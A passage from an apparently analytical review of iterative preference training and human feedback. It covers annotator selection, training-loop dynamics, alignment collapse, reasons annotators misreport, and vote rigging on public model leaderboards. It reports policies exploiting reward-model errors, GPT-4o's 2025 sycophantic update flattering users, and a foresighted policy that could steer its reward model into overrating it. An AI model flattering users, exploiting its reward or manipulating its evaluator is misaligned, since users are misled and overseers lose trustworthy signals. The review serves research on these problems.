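| Method | Win rate, no flips (%) | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 | |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 | |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

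Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but without flips it closed only about half of the gap to iterative DPO, in 42 per cent less time. On Mistral-7B, a larger model, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 15.1 per cent to 17.6, and on Llama-3-8B from 18.2 to 19.3. These improvements are modest given that DP3O needs an extra preference model.

In the last column of win rates, where 45 per cent of the choices were flipped, the preference model had learned almost nothing, and each round of iterative DPO made the policy worse. Picking the best and worst of eight responses makes this more likely, because a poor model's errors are largest at the extremes. DPO then treats those errors as certain. The flips were random and favoured nobody, so the experiment provides little evidence about annotators who misreport on purpose.

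Together, these results mean that an experiment in which a reward model judges new responses can't establish how much new human reports add, because some of the gain was available from the old reports. In the Meta experiments, the reward model did bring in outside information, since its developers had trained it on other data. New human reports are the only source of information about responses unlike any that earlier annotators, or models trained on their reports, have seen.

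### Which pairs to annotate

Developers can also get more out of a round by choosing which pairs to annotate. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, which gives 28 possible pairs per prompt. For each pair they calculated the margin, the difference between the rewards that the current policy implies for the two responses. They then selected one pair per prompt for annotation, either the one with the smallest margin, the one with the largest, or a random one. A reward model called PairRM, rather than a person, picked the preferred response in each selected pair.

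Pairs with small margins worked best, followed by random pairs and then pairs with large margins. The team also ranked pairs by margin across the whole dataset. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 cost more and lowered the policy's win rate. Over several rounds, small-margin pairs kept improving the policy, while random pairs gave little or no further gain. Spending more of the budget in early rounds worked better than spending more in later ones.

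The policy's margin measures its confidence. Its ranking matched PairRM's on 55 per cent of the smallest-margin pairs, hardly better than chance, and on 63 per cent of the largest-margin pairs. A report on a small-margin pair was therefore more likely to correct a mistake.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also argues for asking about near-ties, but defines them by the true rewards. It offers a guarantee on the number of reports needed that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. Near-ties give more precise estimates because the standard error under the Bradley-Terry model is 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). With 100 reports, it is 0.20 for an evenly matched pair and 0.46 for a pair that splits 95 to 5. However, when two responses are almost equally good, it matters little which one the policy gives. The most useful pairs may be those that the policy rates as tied even though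 annotators clearly prefer one response, and nobody can identify these for certain before asking.

Not everyone finds that selection helps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that random choice is a strong competitor to a method that, with the same budget, first looks for prompts where the policy is uncertain and then filters pairs by reward margin. Modern models have learned so much before this stage that a random sample of their responses may contain most of what an annotator could teach them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) provides a common pipeline for comparing selection methods, which keeps a running estimate of how good each response is and how uncertain that estimate is. So far, the evidence for careful selection comes largely from simulated annotators.

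A developer can choose annotators as well as pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reviews methods that send each question to the person whose expertise should improve the reward model most, including one that selects the conversation and the annotator jointly. These methods select for expertise and assume that annotators answer truthfully. That assumption is riskier when the two responses are nearly tied, because a false answer then looks just like an honest difference of opinion.

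### How laboratories collect comparisons

Laboratories adopted repeated rounds of annotation early. Bai and colleagues described updating Anthropic's reward models and policies roughly every week with new human comparisons. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches to keep the reward model accurate on the latest version's responses.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues (2024) reported six rounds of training, each with new human comparisons. They trained the reward model on all the comparisons they had collected, but ran DPO mainly on the most recent batches. This kept the policy's training data close to its current responses, but also gave the annotators who labeled those batches the most direct influence on the policy.

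More recently, some developers have begun to train models on feedback from their users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model to predict whether a response would receive a "love" reaction, then used its predictions as a reward alongside those for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the number of love reactions rose by 28 per cent. But policies also learned to exploit this reward, so the researchers had to balance the objectives carefully.

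Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported a much shorter cycle in *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025). The editor suggests code, and Cursor learns from whether users accept each suggestion. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours.

Users are cheaper than paid annotators, and there are many more of them. But they choose when to react, have no instructions on what counts as a good response, and usually see one response rather than two. Their reactions therefore differ from the comparisons that the Bradley-Terry model describes, because pressing "love" on one response doesn't show what the user would have thought of an alternative.

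### Cycles and collapse with truthful annotators

The loop itself can cause problems, because each policy helps determine the next. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, assuming the true preference probabilities are known exactly, which excludes misreports and sampling error.

They mainly analysed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that maximises a response's chance of winning instead of a Bradley-Terry reward. If β measures the strictness of the KL penalty, the policy in round t + 1 is proportional to

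π_t(y | x)^α × π_ref(y | x)^(1−α) × exp(w_t(x, y) / β)

where w_t(x, y) is the chance that response y beats an opponent sampled in round t. The developer has two other settings to choose. In this formula α, which has nothing to do with the α in DP3O, controls the reference policy: 0 keeps the original one and 1 resets it to the latest policy every round. The share of opponents that come from the current policy is λ, and the rest come from a fixed source.

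Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The sensible policy gives all three equally often. Chen and colleagues proved that a policy that starts close to this one will circle around it forever if

α² + a² × λ² / (3β²) > 1

where a is how far the winning probability exceeds one half, in this case 1/6. With β = 0.1 and all opponents from the current policy, the left side is 0.93 for a fixed reference policy, so small deviations die out. With α = 0.5 it is 1.18, and the policy keeps shifting its favour from one response to another. Taking half of the opponents from a fixed source brings it down to 0.48. With a full reset after every round, the policy never settles at any value of β, provided that some of the opponents come from the current policy.

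The annotators' preferences stay the same, so a developer who sees the policy change from round to round could wrongly conclude that annotators have changed their minds or started to manipulate it. The version that users receive also depends on when training happens to stop.

When preferences have a clear order, the danger is a loss of variety, as with the resets in the contract example. Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this for IPO, in which the policy ends up giving only the top response when α = 1. Partial resets leave some variety, but the concentration increases with λ / (β × (1 − α)), and moving α from 0 to 0.9 multiplies that ratio by ten. Starting from a more varied reference policy doesn't prevent the concentration, because the starting policy's influence fades with each round. They also found the same kinds of behaviour in DPO.

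Using the current policy's responses also has benefits. Chen and colleagues showed that IPO, with any fixed way of sampling opponents, can fail to give the highest probability to a response that beats every other. Sampling better responses more often can correct this, so a developer has reason to mix current and older responses rather than avoid current ones.

To test the theory, the team built 118 cyclic and 4,924 clearly ordered sets of preferences from human scores of four responses each, then ran the formulas for 3,000 rounds without a language model. Less anchoring to fixed data led to wider swings in the cyclic sets and less variety in the ordered ones. The cycles came partly from the method, which compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness, so the count is weak evidence of how common cycles are in practice.

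Evidence from real models is partial. In the Meta experiments, the variety of the policy's word choices fell sharply during online training on mathematics and less during chat training, which fits the predicted concentration. But the rewards in mathematics came from an answer checker, and a loss of variety does no harm if the policy is only dropping wrong answers.

### Alignment collapse and foresighted training

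Chen and colleagues assume that the developer knows the preferences. In practice, the policy learns from a reward model whose errors the policy can exploit. Retraining the reward model on the latest responses should correct these errors, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that it sometimes fails to do so.

They describe the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the policy, with parameters θ, and the follower is the reward model, with parameters φ. Write φ*(θ) for the reward model that results from retraining on judgments of the policy's responses, and J(θ, φ) for the average reward minus the KL penalty. A policy trained with full foresight would maximise J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, the slope of this objective has two parts:

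∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, the steering term, accounts for how current responses change future reward models. Standard training leaves this term out.

Gauthier and colleagues show that including the steering term amounts to giving each response a different reward:

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

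The vector I(x, y) is the influence of the response, meaning how the reward model's parameters would change if the response had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g is the direction of change in those parameters that would most increase the average reward of the policy's responses. If training on a response would lower the policy's scores, the policy has less incentive to produce it.

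Without the steering term, the process can go wrong as follows:

1. The reward model overrates some unusual kind of response.
2. The policy learns to write it, because training rewards any high score, deserved or not.
3. Annotators truthfully report that the response is poor, and the reward model lowers its score.
4. By then the policy has moved into unfamiliar territory, where the reward model makes new errors, and the cycle repeats.

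Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse: the policy keeps earning high scores for poor responses, and retraining fails to bring it back.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximation of the steering term to the policy's objective. The exact term is too expensive for a large model, so FPO considers only how training on a response would change the score of that same response. When annotators give each response a true value U(x, y), the correction is

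−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) × s

where s is the squared length of the reward's gradient and measures how easily training changes the score. Suppose that one response has a score of 5 and a true value of 2, another has a score and true value of 4, s is 1 for both, and the correction has a weight of 0.5. Standard training favours the first response. With the correction, its effective reward drops to 3.5, and the second response wins with 4.

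Developers don't know the true value, so a variant called lookahead FPO estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the older score was probably too high, and the method lowers the score further. For comparisons, it does the same with the difference between two scores.

A policy with full foresight would also benefit from steering the reward model into overrating its responses, because the objective measures the reward model's scores, not true quality. The approximation avoids part of this problem because truthful reports on a response tend to move its score towards its true value. False reports would move the score towards a false value just as readily.

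The first toy experiment represents each response by 50 numbers, of which only three affect its true value. The linear reward model can't represent the true value correctly. Under standard training, the policy raised its score by increasing the 47 irrelevant numbers, and the true value of its responses fell. With FPO, the policy came close to the best possible response. A second toy experiment, with a small neural network as the reward model, showed the same pattern over five repetitions. Both experiments used the version of FPO that has access to the true values.

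Further tests with the neural network showed two simpler remedies. Using 256 units per layer instead of 32 largely eliminated the collapse under standard training. Keeping every past judgment also largely eliminated it, and brought the policy near the optimum even with the smaller network. Keeping the latest 500 judgments instead of the latest 50 did not reliably help.

The earlier guarantees already assume both remedies. A developer who discards old reports, or whose reward model is too simple, has more reason to worry.

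Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, for 500 steps, using one prompt per step. At each step, the policy generated eight short responses and learned from the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the same model served as the annotator and preferred whichever text it assigned a higher probability. The final policies then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and another language model judged their answers.

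| Comparison | Wins for the first method | Wins for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the annotator's true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| FPO with true preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The version that a developer could use won 55 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties, a small advantage from a single training run. The researchers retrained only the last layer of the reward model, and this kind of limited capacity made collapse worst in the toy setting. The simulated annotator favoured probable text, while the final test scored answers for truthfulness. The experiment shows that the correction can be applied to a language model and may help, but it doesn't show that collapse is common in large systems with human annotators.

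### User ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure in a commercial product came from sincere feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

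OpenAI's account doesn't show that the ratings were the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that looked beneficial individually may have done harm together. The company published no experiment that removed only the ratings.

Still, the flattery in this case would have been rewarded even if every user had rated truthfully. Someone who presses thumbs-up because they enjoy being agreed with is reporting a real preference at that moment, though they may later regret acting on the advice.

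OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results from users.

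## Do human annotators report what they actually prefer?

Human annotators often don't report what they actually prefer, but deliberate deception is the least well documented reason. Researchers have directly observed people making mistakes, putting in little effort and disagreeing in good faith. The claim that paid annotators misreport to steer a language model rests mainly on theory and analogies with other activities, such as weather forecasting.

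### Four causes of a "wrong" label

A label looks wrong to a developer when it differs from the majority's choice or from the developer's own. It can have four causes:

- Random error: the annotator has a preference but misreads a response or presses the wrong button.
- Low effort: the annotator answers without forming a preference, for example by always choosing the first response or by passing the question to a language model.
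- Sincere disagreement: the annotator reads both responses and really does prefer the one that most people reject.
- Strategic misreporting: the annotator prefers one response and reports the other to gain something, such as influence or pay.

In the contract example, 73 of 100 truthful reports favour response A. If only 63 do, any of the four could be the reason.

| Cause | What would produce a split of 63 to 37 | What further data would show |
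|---|---|---|
| Random error | 22 reports reversed by accident | The same person gives different answers to the same question |
| Low effort | 43 annotators choosing at random | Very fast answers and failures on easy questions |
| Sincere disagreement | 22 annotators who prefer B as strongly as the others prefer A | Stable answers that fit the person's other answers |
| Strategic misreporting | 10 annotators who favour A and report B | Answers that change with what the annotator stands to gain |

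If each annotator answers only once, a developer can't tell those who sincerely prefer response B from those who chose it by mistake or without reading, however many people answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes four consistency tests that can help. A developer can ask an annotator the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the responses, or ask several questions about the same value. Annotators who make mistakes or don't read will tend to contradict themselves, while those who sincerely prefer B mostly won't.

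A strategic annotator can pass all four tests, because someone who always reports B for the same reason is consistent. To detect strategic reporting, a developer has to vary what annotators stand to gain. The developer could train on the answers of a random half of the annotators, use the other half's answers only for research, and tell each group how its answers will be used. If misreporting lowers the share of reports favouring A from 73 to 63 per cent in the first group, about 340 independent reports per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it would show that some annotators change their answers when they have something to gain, but wouldn't identify which ones.

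### What "truthful" means depends on the annotator's role

All of these tests assume that the developer knows what a truthful answer is. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make this clear, because they rarely say why an annotator's judgment should count. He distinguishes three possible reasons.

On the extension model, annotators judge cases that the designers have no time to judge themselves. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can freely overrule them. On the evidence model, annotators know something that the designers don't, such as whether an answer is correct or what a community thinks. On the authority model, annotators have some right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider population, much as a legislature does, so their choices count even when no answer is correct.

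Each role calls for a different kind of truthful report.

| Role | A truthful annotator reports | Check that fits the role | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | Agreement with the designers' labels | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | What the annotator believes is correct | Agreement among annotators | Is this medication dose right? |
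| Evidence about a community | What the community thinks, or the annotator's own view as one of a representative sample | Neither of these | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? |
| Authority | What the annotator thinks the model should do | Neither of these | Should the model take a side in a political controversy? |

Suppose an annotator finds a joke harmless but knows the company would call it harmful. Reporting "harmful" is truthful under the extension model but a misreport under the authority model. Truthful reporting usually means reporting one's own preference, which fits the authority model best. That definition fits the extension model only if "preference" means the annotator's honest belief about what the designers want.

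Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they used 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators. Anthropic's 2022 project mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. He classes "jury learning" as authority, because a developer chooses which groups of people should determine a classifier's decisions.

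Coyne's classification relies largely on how researchers describe their own methods, and some papers fit any of the three categories. His more practical point is that annotators can interpret the same instructions differently. OpenAI told its annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One conscientious annotator might apply company policy, another their own conscience, and a third community standards, so all three could answer honestly and still disagree. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little, though he says researchers still need to test how instructions affect annotators' judgments.

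He recommends separating questions of style, fact, offence and politics, and collecting answers to each in its own way. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each kind of answer counts in training. But the developer can at least define a misreport for each kind of question.

### What agreement rates show

The most common check on preference data is how often two annotators choose the same response. *TaP* (2025), a project on generating such data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80 per cent of 300 randomly selected samples, and contrasts this with a range of 60 to 75 per cent. Rates from different datasets are hard to compare because agreement depends on how close the responses are in quality.

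Annotators can agree at a low rate even when they are all completely honest. If two annotators independently choose A with probability 0.73 each, they agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two truthful annotators with the same underlying reward would therefore disagree on about 39 out of 100 such pairs. To agree 80 per cent of the time, each would have to choose the favoured response 89 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.

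A high agreement rate doesn't prove honesty either. Annotators who copy each other's answers, or who all consult the same language model, will agree almost perfectly. In the same project, language models serving as annotators agreed with one another on more than 90 per cent of samples, well above the human rate. They agreed with human annotators up to 90 per cent of the time, so their labels were reasonable substitutes on those samples. But models can agree because they share tendencies, so their agreement with one another is, on its own, weak evidence of what people prefer.

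Some disagreement remains even among careful experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined safety ratings of mental health AI and found that experts disagreed because they followed different clinical philosophies. The paper argues that averaging cannot resolve such differences. It also cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that in preference data generally, several responses can be acceptable, and that training towards a single target keeps the model from learning this.

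This evidence is direct, since the experts were judging AI responses. It is also a problem for a developer who wants to catch dishonest annotators by looking for outliers. If two clinicians on a panel of ten belong to a minority school of thought, they will repeatedly disagree with the rest, in the same direction and on the same topics. Two clinicians trying to push the model towards a treatment they sell would produce the same pattern.

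### Annotators without a settled preference

An annotator may also have no preference to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of numerical human ratings.

The researchers first looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent). The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of pairs. The overall PRISM rate could be lower because a few consistent annotators supplied a large share of the pairs.

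Similar items may still differ in ways that matter, so the team then examined 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases (57 per cent) reflected no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. In one of these, an annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. These shares depend on how the researchers read each case, and they apply only to cases already known to be inconsistent, not to all ratings.

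In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, wording had a large effect. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17 per cent of the time. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The analysis covers 100 annotators but only seven pairs of prompts, so the exact percentage could easily change with other prompts.

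Such errors can bias the overall result. The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a bias towards permissive judgments, but carelessness could have the same effect, because random ratings pull an average towards the middle of the scale and make clearly harmful prompts look milder. As evidence against carelessness, they report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of them.

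The finding applies less clearly to the comparisons used in iterative preference learning. An annotator who gives the same greeting 50 points one day and 100 the next may only be using the scale loosely, and might still choose consistently between two greetings. Inconsistency is likely to be worst for pairs of similar quality, which some selection methods deliberately send to annotators.

### Low effort and borrowed answers

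Researchers can observe low effort fairly directly, at least when a task has known answers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers because of inattention or poor quality. They still had to pay everyone, so 100 usable answers cost 93 dollars instead of 41. A small group of local students cost 69 dollars per 100 answers. The students were 81 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English, but the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

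More than half is a very high share, and it comes from one small sample. It also includes both people who didn't try and people who tried but did badly. Still, without right answers to check against, it would have been much harder for the researchers to tell which 18 people to keep.

Since 2023, crowd workers have also been able to save effort by asking a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran a summarisation task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowd-work site. They used keystrokes and an automatic text classifier to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the rate at around 30 per cent when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use a model and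 making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 reported seeing language-model use, as did 60 per cent of those with more than five years of experience. These figures don't measure how many workers used language models, only how many researchers noticed it. The usual clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, which are weak evidence. Only nine of the 44 had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool. Nine of the survey's own respondents also admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it.

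All of these studies concern written text, so they are indirect evidence about annotators who compare two responses. Comparing responses takes less work than writing a summary, so annotators save less effort by asking a model. Model use is also far harder to detect in comparisons, because the only output is a click, with no writing style to examine. A developer would have to rely on response times or notice that some annotators agree with a particular model suspiciously often.

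Answers copied from a model also violate the assumption that reports are independent. If 30 of the 100 annotators in the contract example asked the same model, and it always chose the longer response, B, the reports for A would fall from 73 to about 51, even though none of the 30 were trying to promote B.

### Evidence of strategic misreporting

Two papers on iterative training with several annotators make the most direct case that annotators might deliberately misreport their preferences. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that annotators want as much influence as possible over the combined answer. In their example, a user privately gives a response a middling rating but reports 0 or 10 to pull the average towards that rating. If nine people have given a response 5 and the tenth thinks it deserves 7, a truthful report brings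 the average to 5.2, while a report of 10 brings it to 5.5, which is closer to what the tenth person wants.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, add pay as a second motive for misreporting. The papers give good reasons to expect misreporting, but they don't measure it. The earlier paper's simulations used randomly generated annotator preferences. As evidence that people do misreport, Hao and Duan cite earlier research on weather forecasters and crowd workers.

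Some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, which is known as the wet bias. It is easy to measure because forecasts can soon be checked against the weather. If a forecaster announces a 20 per cent chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on only 10 of them, the forecasts overstated the chance. Hao and Duan interpret the bias as an attempt to influence a platform's final prediction. Forecasters could also be trying to please the public, which forgives an unexpectedly dry day more readily than unexpected rain. Either way, the bias shows that professionals will misstate a probability they could report honestly. The comparison with annotators is only an analogy, because they judge texts and there is usually no later outcome against which to check their answers.

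The second example concerns questions that decide who may take a paid task. According to studies that Hao and Duan cite, a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers falsely claimed a required demographic background, previous experience or ownership of a device. This is closer to annotation, since the people and the websites can be the same. But these workers lied about themselves rather than the task, and the lie gave them immediate access to better-paid work. An annotator who prefers A but reports B gains nothing unless the developer's payments or the future model depend on that answer.

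Annotators who falsely claim to be eligible can damage training data even if they report every later preference sincerely. On Coyne's evidence model, an annotator's judgment of a medical answer counts because of what the annotator knows. If someone invents a medical qualification and then honestly reports which answer looks better, the developer receives a layperson's opinion labeled as an expert's.

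None of this research observed paid annotators steering a language model. It shows that some people misreport when it benefits them, but not how many annotators do so or how much their reports differ from their preferences.

### Manipulation of public votes

Research on public voting sites comes closer, because their users compare language models' responses. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user sees two responses from unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Companies use the rankings in their marketing, so they can benefit from false votes.

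*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested how easily an attacker could change the rankings. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, adding only hundreds of false votes raised a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that an attack would take roughly a thousand votes on a site without bot protection or other defences. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because the researchers could identify which model had written a response more than 95 per cent of the time. They worked on an offline copy and developed countermeasures with the site's operators.

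Both studies show that manipulation is feasible, not that it has happened. The same is true of a study by researchers at MIT and IBM Research, described in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, which found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, the leading model had lost to a much weaker one. The voters may have been careless, mischievous or sincerely impressed, and it's impossible to tell which from the votes alone. The researchers also had the whole dataset when they chose those two votes, which an attacker voting in real time wouldn't have.

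A company can improve its leaderboard position by choosing which results to publish, even if every voter answers truthfully. Critics of Arena objected that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best score. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it would state explicitly that every company may test several versions. It also argued that the resulting bias disappears quickly as new votes come in.

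### Motives in different settings

Annotators may want to be paid, to save effort or to influence the model, and how much each motive matters depends on who they are. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan treat effort and truthfulness as separate choices. For example, an annotator can work hard to deceive a developer, or give an honest first impression after barely reading.

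Contractors who are paid a fixed amount per comparison earn the most by working quickly. The chance to influence the model is a weak motive for most of them. Someone who supplied 1,000 of the roughly 1.4 million new comparisons for Llama 2 would have provided 0.07 per cent of the total, and would probably never learn what effect their answers had. Pay can also give annotators a reason to hide what they think. If a developer keeps only annotators who agree with its own labels, those with unusual views earn more by guessing what the developer wants. On the extension model, such guessing is their job, but a developer who then presents the data as the public's view has unknowingly paid for false reports.

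Experts on a small panel have more reason to try to influence the result. Each of ten panellists provides a tenth of the answers, often on a subject tied to their career, and may have colleagues or clients who would benefit from a particular result. A clinician may even feel a duty to exaggerate a small concern because others on the panel seem complacent. But experts also have more to lose if someone catches them misreporting their views.

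Users of a public chatbot are unpaid. Those who rate its responses may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and most have no reason to plan several steps ahead. But anyone who can vote on Arena and holds a bet on its leaderboard has a direct financial reason to misreport. Struct, a site that lists prediction markets, shows such bets. One, with about $77,500 of trading, was on whether the next Claude Mythos model to join the leaderboard would debut with a score of at least 1530.

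Organisations have the strongest motive and the most means to skew the votes. A company that sells a model, or a campaign group that wants a chatbot to favour its position, can pay many people to vote the same way or run many accounts itself. It can also recruit people who sincerely agree with it, and a site that checks only for dishonest votes would miss them.

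## How far can one strategic annotator move a model?

One annotator can reverse what a policy learns when the others are almost evenly divided. Suppose five people judge responses A and B. Four put the chance that A is better at 0.4, and the fifth puts it at 0.7. The mean is 0.46, so the group slightly favours B. If the fifth reports 1 instead, the mean rises to 0.52 and the group seems to favour A.

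Training magnifies this small difference. Suppose the developer collects a very large number of comparisons in which A wins at the mean rate, fits Bradley-Terry rewards to them, and trains with β = 0.1. The reference policy gives A and B equally often. If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the estimated reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)), and the odds that the trained policy gives A rather than B are

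(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10.

| | All truthful | Fifth annotator reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean report for A | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Estimated reward gap | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Policy gives A, round 1 | 17% | 69% |
| Policy gives A, round 2 with a reset | 4% | 83% |

In the last row, the developer resets the reference policy after the first round, and the annotators give the same reports again.

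The misreport helps the fifth annotator and hurts the other four. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of A, and a probability of 0.4 to a gap of 0.41 in favour of B. After the first round, the misreport has raised the fifth annotator's average reward by 0.44 and lowered the other four's by a total of 0.85.

### What the example assumes

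The figures depend heavily on β and also on the reference policy. With β = 1, the policy would reproduce the mean and give A 46 or 52 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, the figures would be 42 or 54 per cent. If instead the reference policy already gave A 90 per cent of the time, the first-round figures would be 64 and 95 per cent.

The misreport has less effect in a larger group. With nine annotators at 0.4 instead of four, it raises the policy's probability of giving A from 6 to 17 per cent. With 99, the probability rises from 1.9 to 2.2 per cent. The misreport does the most damage when it pushes the mean across one half. Narrow majorities may be common in some datasets, since Ghafouri and colleagues reversed many verdicts by removing inconsistent annotators.

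The example also treats the shares as exact. With only 100 truthful comparisons, 20 from each annotator, chance alone would put A ahead about 18 per cent of the time.

Finally, the fifth annotator gains from exaggerating only because the other four don't exaggerate in response. If they reported 0 while the fifth reported 1, the mean would be 0.2, and the policy would give A about one time in a million.

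The form of a truthful report depends on what the system asks for. An annotator who sees a pair once and clicks the better response can only send a 0 or a 1. If all five did that truthfully, the mean would again be 0.2, and the fifth annotator would have no way to exaggerate. The example fits a system that asks for a probability or a rating, or annotators whose choices vary from prompt to prompt. Someone who prefers short answers on 70 per cent of prompts, for instance, could claim to prefer them on every prompt.

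Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a general version of this point. They consider a model that gives each response as often as its reward model predicts people would choose it, as the policy in the example does when β = 1. Training such a model on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same effect on people's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. If annotators always choose their favourite, the method is strategyproof, because whoever is picked does best by naming their real favourite. If truthful choices are partly random, annotators can manipulate the result by reporting a preference more consistently than they hold it.

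The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the model faces the same mix of questions in deployment as in training, and that it samples responses in proportion to the predictions. Training with a small β violates the last assumption because it concentrates the model on whichever response ranks highest.

### A false preference that pays

Responses differ in many ways, which gives a strategic annotator more to misreport. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. Each annotator has their own weights and judges a fixed set of comparisons. To get a policy that scores well on their true weights, a strategic annotator chooses false weights and answers every comparison as a person with those weights would, which includes sometimes choosing the response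 that the false weights score lower.

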